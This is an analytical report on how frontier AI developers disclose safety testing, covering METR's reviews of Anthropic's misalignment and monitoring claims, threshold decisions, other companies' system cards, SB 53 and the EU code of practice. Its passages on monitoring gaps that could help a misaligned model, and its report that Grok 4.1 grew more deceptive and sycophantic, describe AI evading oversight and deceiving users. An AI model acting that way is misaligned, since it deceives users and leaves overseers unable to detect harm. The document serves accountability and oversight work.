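METR has been able to examine the later steps in the chain because Anthropic has shown it non-public material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, based its case about misalignment on eight main claims. The first was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others were that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it did exist.

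Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

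The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating will hold. If a model is rated low because it lacks the ability to do much harm undetected, the argument weakens with each more capable model. An argument based on good monitoring or sound training might still apply to the next one. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it listed among the report's limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Two organizations that agree on a "low" rating in July can therefore still expect different levels of risk in December.

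Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think that the company's monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to omit the examples, since knowing specific gaps in monitoring would help an attacker and could help a misaligned model. It could still have published an overall rating of the monitoring that took those gaps into account.

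METR's reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks.

#### A disagreement near a factor of two

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Its staff, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to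 1.3 or 3 times.

On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) questioned a threshold decision. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The threshold was apparently AI doubling the pace of progress.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and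 suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both versions put the best estimate below the threshold, so the public version didn't contradict what Anthropic believed. But it left out how close the decision was. A reader who saw "1.97, and possibly more than 2" would expect the next model to cross the threshold, if this one hadn't already. Outsiders couldn't determine from the public wording whether this model had crossed it.

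Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern about research methods, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's interpretation instead of Anthropic's.

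### Can a hired auditor do better?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants.

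He is right about authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. But METR's record is some evidence against the rest of his argument. METR caught the miscounted survey response, called the evidence in one report inadequate and questioned a threshold determination in another. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. A reviewer with close ties to a company can evidently still criticize it in public. None of METR's criticisms is known to have delayed a release, and its review of the February report came out in May, when Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months.

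More companies are about to bring in outside auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, the six agreed that each would have its own safety team and an outside auditor in place "to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

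The agreement could extend outside scrutiny to companies that have had less of it than Anthropic. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish. The list of deadlines also includes none for publishing their findings. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have a month before the board committee is due to meet, which is about long enough for the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe.

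The phrase "monitor model safety" also doesn't specify what an auditor would check. An auditor who checked only whether a company followed its own procedures could approve the survey of 16 employees because someone conducted it and recorded the answers. To check a threshold determination, an auditor would have to ask whether the survey could support the conclusion, and would need the private evidence and permission to publish a disagreement.

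### Comparing decisions made from the same evidence

Developers and critics disagree about whether a developer's judgment is reliable enough for the public to accept without seeing all the reasons. They could test this by having a developer write down its decision rule before each major release and give an outside team its full evidence, but not its conclusion. The team would decide independently, and both would then publish their answers. Agreement in all of 20 cases would be encouraging, though the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

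To test whether the omissions matter, a second team could make the same determination from the public report alone. If it usually agreed with the team that had seen everything, a short card would be good enough for this purpose. If it was regularly more reassured than that team, the developer would be withholding facts that change the answer. METR's findings about Anthropic's monitoring and the factor of two both suggest the second outcome, but they come from one company's report, and the reviewers knew Anthropic's conclusion before they started.

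## How developers changed their reports

By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI were all publishing more about their tests than in early 2025. The critics' influence is harder to determine because developers rarely credit them when changing a report. California's SB 53 also came into force in January 2026, so a fuller report that spring may have resulted more from the law than from any complaint. Readers can still check whether a change added the information critics had said was missing.

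### OpenAI's hub

OpenAI was the first to change its reporting. On May 14, 2025, about a month after declining to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, it published the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), a web page of scores on four kinds of text-only tests. The tests measure whether a model complies with requests for prohibited content, whether jailbreaks work on it, how often it gets facts wrong, and whose instructions it follows when a user's instructions conflict with those of OpenAI or the company that built the app.

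The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* presented the hub as a response to doubts about how seriously OpenAI took safety. OpenAI mentioned no critics on the page and described the hub as part of an effort to "communicate more proactively about safety".

The hub partly answered a complaint by Fortune's reporters that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 was riskier than earlier models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the hub covered GPT-4.1, so outsiders could now see how well it refused harmful requests. But the hub had no tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI called its contents "a subset" and referred readers to the system cards for a fuller picture, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

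Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that OpenAI intended to update the hub with "major model updates". It updated the hub at least once. A tutorial called *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, online by February 2026, lists several sets of test questions that weren't on the hub in May 2025. OpenAI had also released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 by that February, so one known update is weak evidence that it kept to its plan.

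### Addenda and change logs

OpenAI's later website, *Deployment safety*, addresses the critics' complaints better. It lists system cards alongside addenda for smaller releases, including an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. In an earlier addendum, OpenAI compared the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. Kevin Bankston had warned in 2025 that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the original model, and OpenAI now often reports on such versions separately. However, it tests the Pro settings separately only where it thinks they could change the risk.

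The site also lets OpenAI correct a card in public. The GPT-6 Astra change log has six entries. OpenAI clarified the alignment tests in two entries on September 9. In one, it explained which tests it had built after training the model and added that finding no failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings. In the other, it removed a chart to reduce confusion. In three entries on September 22, it corrected the health scores, added an appendix on two smaller models and pointed to updated alignment tests. The last entry, from September 29, adds an appendix on Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra.

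That last entry partly addresses Miles Brundage's objection that a system card should cover more than the model. The log is less useful for tracking corrections, because the entry on the health scores omits the old scores. Readers who hadn't saved the page can't tell from the log how large the error was.

### A card with numbers for its thresholds

OpenAI's most useful change was to state in a system card what biology results would have changed its conclusion. In October 2025, Reed and colleagues had found that none of three leading reports stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) sets an "indicative threshold" for each biology test and counts how many the model passed.

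| Level | Test | Threshold | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Above |
| High | Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 54% | Below (44.14%) |
| High | Hands-on knowledge of biological threats | 80% | Above |
| High | Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Above |
| Critical | Picking the protein that binds | 30% | Below |
| Critical | Designing DNA sequences | Beat a free design tool 90% of the time | Below |
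| Critical | Predicting how well virus shells package | 0.600 | Not run (July version: 0.529) |

Three of the four High tests came out above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated the model as High. It would not have done so if it had required all four, so readers need to know the rule as well as the scores. OpenAI skipped the last of the three Critical tests because the other two results were already below their thresholds and, under its majority rule, the third couldn't have changed the outcome. That reasoning is sound, but the July version had scored fairly close to that test's threshold, and readers can't see whether the August version moved closer.

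OpenAI calls this the "currently applicable" majority rule but doesn't say when it adopted the rule, so readers can't tell whether the rule came before the scores.

The virology test is the clearest case of a developer crediting an outsider for a change. OpenAI had given o3 the easier format, but for the August card it used the harder one, following "SecureBio's preferred settings". OpenAI also explains in the card that it set the threshold at 31%, as an estimate of the 80th percentile, by rounding the 30.8% scored by a human expert at the 78th percentile. Human experts averaged 22.1%.

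Disclosure of elicitation improved less. OpenAI writes that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", which is too vague to check. It gives the number of attempts for its tests on web applications and simulated networks, but not for the four biology tests that decided the High rating. It also says it tested dangerous abilities at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound", but later in the same card it calls the results "a lower bound". The second description is correct. In guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI cited a UK test in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the limit, and OpenAI wrote that a score shouldn't count as a ceiling in such cases.

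OpenAI was more careful about versions. ChatGPT users got the August models, while people using its coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July ones, and the card labels the two by month. OpenAI disclosed that it had run the cybersecurity tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints" and had added no training meant to improve cyber abilities afterwards. It had not explained this for o1 in December 2024. But it didn't publish scores for both the checkpoint and the final model, so readers still can't tell how much difference the remaining training made. It ran no tests of AI self-improvement, on the grounds that the August Sol was about as capable as the July one on several general tests.

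### Google's two-part reports

Google now makes its main argument about severe risk in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework. The report for Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month as the model, which addressed the complaint about timing for that model. Google doesn't seem to have said that criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted the change.

The new reports also cover more subjects, including manipulation. Google tests for this partly by having people talk with the model and measuring whether their beliefs change. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, the odds of a change in belief were up to 3.6 times as high with Gemini 3.1 Pro as with a non-AI baseline. Google judged this to be below its alert threshold, as it had for Gemini 3 Pro, which had the same maximum. Readers would also need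 to know the threshold to check that judgment.

The institute recorded that Google had changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests and had described all the changes in its documentation. Disclosing the changes addresses the o1 complaint better than saying nothing would, but it doesn't measure their effect.

The two-part format works less well for models that come between the long reports. The institute found that the Gemini 3.1 Pro card mentioned only one aspect of elicitation, Deep Think, a mode that gives the model more time to reason. The institute took everything else, such as the tools and scaffolds, from the Gemini 3 Pro report. A reader has to do the same and assume that Google tested the newer model in the same way. Google went further with Gemini 3.5 Flash, relying on an older model's results without publishing the comparison.

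### Anthropic's recurring reports

Anthropic already published long cards, so it had less to fix in their timing and length. Its transparency hub, a website, condenses the cards into short summaries and adds figures on matters such as banned accounts. The summaries are easier to read than a 200-page card, but they don't add testing conditions that the card omits.

The Risk Reports are a bigger change. They include models that only Anthropic's staff use, and the company published them in February and August 2026, as planned. Regular reports can reflect changes in the evidence about a model after its release, which a launch-day card can't. They also give outsiders such as METR something to review.

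Anthropic's reasoning about thresholds has become more explicit. In April 2026, it gave two reasons for judging that Claude Opus 4.7 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. It had seen no sustained doubling in the speed of progress that it could attribute to AI, and the model didn't seem close to replacing its research staff, especially senior staff. The staff survey that METR criticized for Opus 4.6 now served only as supporting evidence. METR published its criticism in May, so Anthropic can't have been responding to the published review, though METR may have raised the point privately.

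The second reason still depends on the qualitative judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers wanted Anthropic to replace such judgments with numerical thresholds. Thresholds would make the decisions easier to check, but Anthropic has found that new models soon pass most of the tests it could use.

Controlled trials of how much a model helps people with difficult biology tasks have become less common. Anthropic ran them for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, where it relied on expert testers and automated tasks instead. The Future of Life Institute also found no mention of a randomized trial of this kind by OpenAI since the GPT-5 card. Such trials are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring whether a person can do more harm with the model than without it, which is what the thresholds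 are about.

### Meta's new report

Meta improved the most. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted about one page on severe risks in the Llama 4 card. Meta wrote that experts had tested whether Llama 4 could help people carry out attacks with chemical, biological and other weapons, but it published no scores, description of the tests or risk level. It reported nothing on AI research or misalignment.

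For Muse Spark, released in April 2026, Meta published a separate safety and preparedness report with more than 50 pages on chemical and biological risk, cybersecurity and loss of control. Without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons. Meta judged that its safeguards lowered the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model on that basis. The Llama 4 card did not give that model's risk level for these weapons, with or without safeguards.

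Meta also described its elicitation in some detail. On one set of hacking exercises, it reported results for one to 30 attempts per task and let the model submit up to 100 answers for each. It gave the model a terminal and a standard kit of hacking tools. In biology, it tested a helpful-only version of the model. For security reasons, it ran some sensitive biology tests on an isolated cluster without outside tools, and it called those results a lower-bound estimate.

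The institute recorded that Meta ran its final round of safety tests on the same version that it released, which a skeptical reader would check first after the dispute over Maverick. That dispute was about a leaderboard, though, and the new report more directly answers the complaint that the Llama 4 card was thin. Possible explanations for the improvement include the earlier criticism, the change in leadership of Meta's AI work between the two models, and SB 53, which had taken effect by then.

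### xAI after Grok 4

In July 2025, the institute found no safety card for Grok 3. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August 2025, weeks after releasing the model. Its card for Grok 4.1 is dated November 17, 2025, the day it released that model.

The contents improved less. The Grok 4.1 card includes scores on public benchmarks in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with some human scores for comparison, but assigns no risk level. It shows that Grok 4.1 performed much like Grok 4 in biology, but not whether xAI considers that dangerous. The card doesn't cover AI research. On elicitation, the institute found only that xAI had tested versions without safeguards. The institute also noted that Grok 4.1 had become more deceptive and more inclined to flatter users, and xAI deserves some credit for publishing this.

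xAI published a much fuller card with Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, called Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any extensive documentation of this kind.

### What improved and what did not

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version tested** | Names near-final checkpoints, but doesn't measure their difference from the release | Described late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but cleared 3.5 Flash on an older model's results | Uses final snapshots unless stated, but Fable's fallback model complicates outside tests | Tested the released Muse Spark; no clear gap | Tested the released Grok 4; nothing recorded for Grok 4.1 |
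| **Elicitation** | Gives attempts for several cyber tests, but not for the main biology tests | Describes tools in long reports, but hardly at all in the Gemini 3.1 Pro card | Describes tools and trials, but ran no human trial for Opus 4.7 | Reports up to 30 attempts, but ran some biology tests without outside tools | Tests without safeguards, but says little else about Grok 4.1 |
| **Timing** | Reports on small updates and dates its corrections, but has no separate cards for Pro | Published the Gemini 3 Pro report in the launch month, but no long report for 3.5 Flash | Adds regular Risk Reports, but outside reviews come months later | Published a long report within two months of launch, but has set no firm deadline | Ended the delay by Grok 4.1, but had no extensive card until Grok 4.6 |
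| **Threshold reasoning** | Gives numbers and a majority rule in biology, but can change the rule | States a conclusion for each risk, but not always the scores | Gives reasons, but the last step is staff judgment | Gives risk before and after safeguards, but few measurable thresholds | Compares scores with other models, but gave Grok 4.1 no risk level |

### Three editions of one index

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to a repeated outside measure. Its staff collect public evidence on each company, add the company's survey answers, and organize the material under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then grade the domains they know from A to F, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute averages their grades. In the July 2026 edition, which used evidence up to June 3, Anthropic came first overall with a C+. OpenAI and Google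 DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F.

One indicator covers tests for dangerous abilities in each company's flagship model. The institute's notes on it from July 2025, late 2025 and July 2026 all discuss four areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI research, and misalignment. The table shows the number of areas in which the institute found that a company had disclosed at least some safety testing.

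| Company | July 2025 | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Meta | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| xAI | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count confirms that Meta and xAI caught up in coverage, at different times, and the two Chinese companies did not. It can't show whether the top three improved, because they already had full marks in 2025. Meta also received two points for Llama 4 for tests it mentioned but didn't describe.

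The grades don't help much with that question, because the experts grade whole domains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, a domain that also includes outside testing and rewards for people who report flaws. The information sharing domain is even broader. A company that described its tests perfectly could still lose marks there for its stance on regulation, for not answering the institute's own survey, or for not endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

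In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted pages and rated the level of detail as minimal, moderate or high. In late 2025 it dropped both measures and began to record whether a company had tested the version it released. This was a better measure, but readers can no longer compare the level of detail from one edition to the next.

Some entries are also hard to rely on. For Opus 4.7, the 2026 edition lists Anthropic's hacking exercises as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 with ten trials in another, and these measures can give very different results. For GPT-5.5, the institute wrote that OpenAI had tested the released version, then listed "multiple pre-release checkpoints" among the methods. Both could be true if OpenAI used the released version only in the last round, but readers would have to check the system card to find out which results came from which version.

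### Counting pages and words

The July 2025 edition of the index shows why length, though easy to measure, is a poor way to score a report.

| Document | Total pages | Pages on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (two models) | 122 | 36 |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 | 14.5 | 1 |

Ranking the documents by total length would put DeepSeek above Google, although DeepSeek's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety tests. Counting only the pages on severe risks fixes that error but leaves other problems. Two of the documents cover two models each. Google had put further results in a separate 45-page paper, and Anthropic had put its safeguards in a separate 25-page report. The Llama 4 card was a web page, so its page count depended on how the browser printed it.

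Free Systems counted words instead. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, or roughly 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They report an average of about 30,700 words for system cards. Dividing the total by 22 gives only about 21,600, so the higher figure presumably excludes the shorter model cards. The longest OpenAI card in the collection, GPT-6 Astra's, has about 28,000 words, so Anthropic's cards must be raising the average.

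System cards are hard to compare because companies often run different tests. Even when two cards share a benchmark, the companies may have used different reasoning effort, tools or subsets of the questions. Free Systems, which treated the length of system cards as a problem for readers rather than a sign of openness, tried to make comparison easier by reducing each model to a trading card on its website. The trading card for OpenAI's Astra lists a "CAP" score of 99, a few benchmark results and the length of its system card. The score appears to rate the model's capability, not how well OpenAI described the tests. A second round of grading against STREAM could show whether reporting improved, but the trading cards can't, because they are a single snapshot from September 2026.

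In OpenAI's August card, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol passed 83.3% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 92.3% for the older GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 has results for 13 scenarios and Sol for only 12, because the table lists "n/a" for Sol in the Online Retailer scenario. With a result there, Sol's pass rate would have been 76.9% if it failed or 84.6% if it passed.

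## What California's SB 53 and the EU code of practice require

The companies' voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024 set no deadline for reporting on a particular model and didn't cover most testing conditions. California and the European Union now have rules that fill some of these gaps. California requires a developer to publish a report by the day it releases a model, though the report can be short. In the EU, a developer that follows the code of practice writes a very detailed report for a regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

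### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The law covers any developer that has trained or started to train a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies.

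OpenAI issued no safety report on GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, whether that reason was valid would depend on how much computing power went into the model, and o3's higher scores wouldn't matter.

SB 53 requires only a "large frontier developer" to report on risk, meaning one whose revenue, combined with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish some basic facts about each model but no risk results, and they aren't subject to the law's civil penalty.

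SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. SB 53 therefore does not require developers to report how often their models make things up or flatter users.

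### What a developer must publish in California

A frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize:

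- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- the other steps it took to follow its safety framework

The developer can include all of this in a system card. The law encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but doesn't require them, and it sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries. A large developer could arguably comply with one paragraph saying that it had tested the model for each catastrophic risk under its framework, found it below every threshold and used one outside evaluator. The paragraph wouldn't have to mention the checkpoint, the tools or the number of attempts.

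The deadline is much firmer. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A trial with a few hundred vetted testers would probably qualify for this exception. Google might also have claimed the exception for its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that would have been hard to defend because anyone could use the model.

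The law is less clear about updates because it doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A Pro setting might therefore need a report from one company but not from another.

### Promises that become binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators and manages risks from models used internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe the tests.

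A company violates SB 53 if its framework promises to test a version of the model without safeguards, using the best scaffold the company has, and it fails to do so. If the framework promises only to "conduct appropriate evaluations", the Attorney General would have much more trouble proving a violation. Precise promises therefore carry more legal risk than vague ones, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to be vague. A company can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

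Some of the required information goes only to the state. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries could cover a system like the o3 preview, which was stronger than the o3 that OpenAI later sold, but they are exempt from the state's public records law.

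### Redactions, misleading statements and penalties

A developer may redact a document it publishes under SB 53 to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. However, a developer that leaves the checkpoint out of a summary may have written a short summary without redacting anything, in which case it doesn't have to explain the omission.

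The ban on misleading statements may do more to discourage such omissions. Frontier developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that wrote "we tested the released model" after testing only an earlier checkpoint could violate the ban if the difference mattered. It is less clear whether a company would violate it by publishing the checkpoint's score under the released model's name without mentioning the checkpoint.

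Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face the penalty, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but bad publicity would probably cost a large developer more. The law also protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General. This protection could matter a great deal, because outsiders usually can't tell whether a company tested its model as it promised.

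### How the EU code relates to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, and Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

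The Act doesn't spell out how to do this, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice, which it published on July 10, 2025. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

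The Commission lists 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, which can skip the safety and security chapter if they don't plan to build a model with systemic risk. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, and no Chinese company was on the list when the news site TechInformed reported on it.

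### What the model report must contain

Under the safety and security chapter, a provider writes a Model Report before it places a model on the EU market. The required contents include several things that critics of system cards had looked for in vain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and how the provider ran the tests
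- how the testers elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human scores, where those apply, and across model versions and test settings
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the access, time and other resources that internal and outside evaluators had
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold

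The samples and testing conditions fill gaps that Reed et al. and Staufer et al. found in earlier reports. Requiring "all results" also makes it harder to select a convenient score. A provider that tested ten checkpoints and relied on the lowest score would have to include the other nine scores if they were relevant to understanding the risk.

The chapter doesn't separately require a provider to name the checkpoint, but a provider can't compare scores across versions without identifying the versions. The provider must also describe each version it will put on the market, with any differences in risk and safeguards. In the glossary of *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely.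 A provider therefore can't limit its report to the best-behaved product.

The provider's elicitation must at least match what the attackers in its risk scenarios could do and the tools and scaffolds it expects customers to use. The chapter treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, including those by outside testers, but allows the time to vary with the risk and the method. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026, roughly a quarter of that minimum.

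Samwald and colleagues also address the gap between testing and release. Each provider must define measurable risk tiers and, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for "under-elicitation of model evaluations". This is close to Rohin Shah's argument for relying on earlier checkpoints, except that the provider must write down its margin and defend it to a regulator.

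#### Updates and closely related models

If a change materially undermines the case that a model is safe enough, the provider must update its report. The chapter's examples of changes that could do this include further training, new tools and letting the model use more computing power to answer, as a Pro setting does. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

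A provider can do less for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, it has to show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenario and scores no higher than a safe reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. If Google had used this route for Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would have had to give the regulator its justification for the comparison, including the benchmark results it left out of the public card.

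One weakness is that any model already on the market when the code came out can serve as the reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider doesn't need to have put that older model through the full assessment.

### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

Providers must send the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they place the model on the market. They can't redact the report, even to protect trade secrets, unless national security law requires them to. EU confidentiality rules then apply to the report. The AI Office can ask for more samples and for detailed records of the evaluations.

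A provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The provider must still send an interim report without delay, with its justification for accepting the risks and any developments that materially change the wider risks. The evaluation methods and detailed results can come later. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before even the AI Office knows how the provider tested it.

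The public is entitled to much less. Providers must publish summaries of their Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The provider can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Unlike in California, it doesn't have to mark or explain what it removed. The code sets no deadline for the summary and doesn't require one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe.

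Outside testers may give the public more information. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, its provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators can publish their findings, and the provider can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. If enough evaluators use this access, they could check whether the released model matches the results in its system card.

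### When the EU rules take effect

The duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts on August 2, 2027 (Hill, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). These include Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and developers may well have retired such models by then.

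Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The fines apply only to violations of the AI Act. Falling short of the code is not in itself an offense, but the company would need another way to prove that it had complied with the Act.

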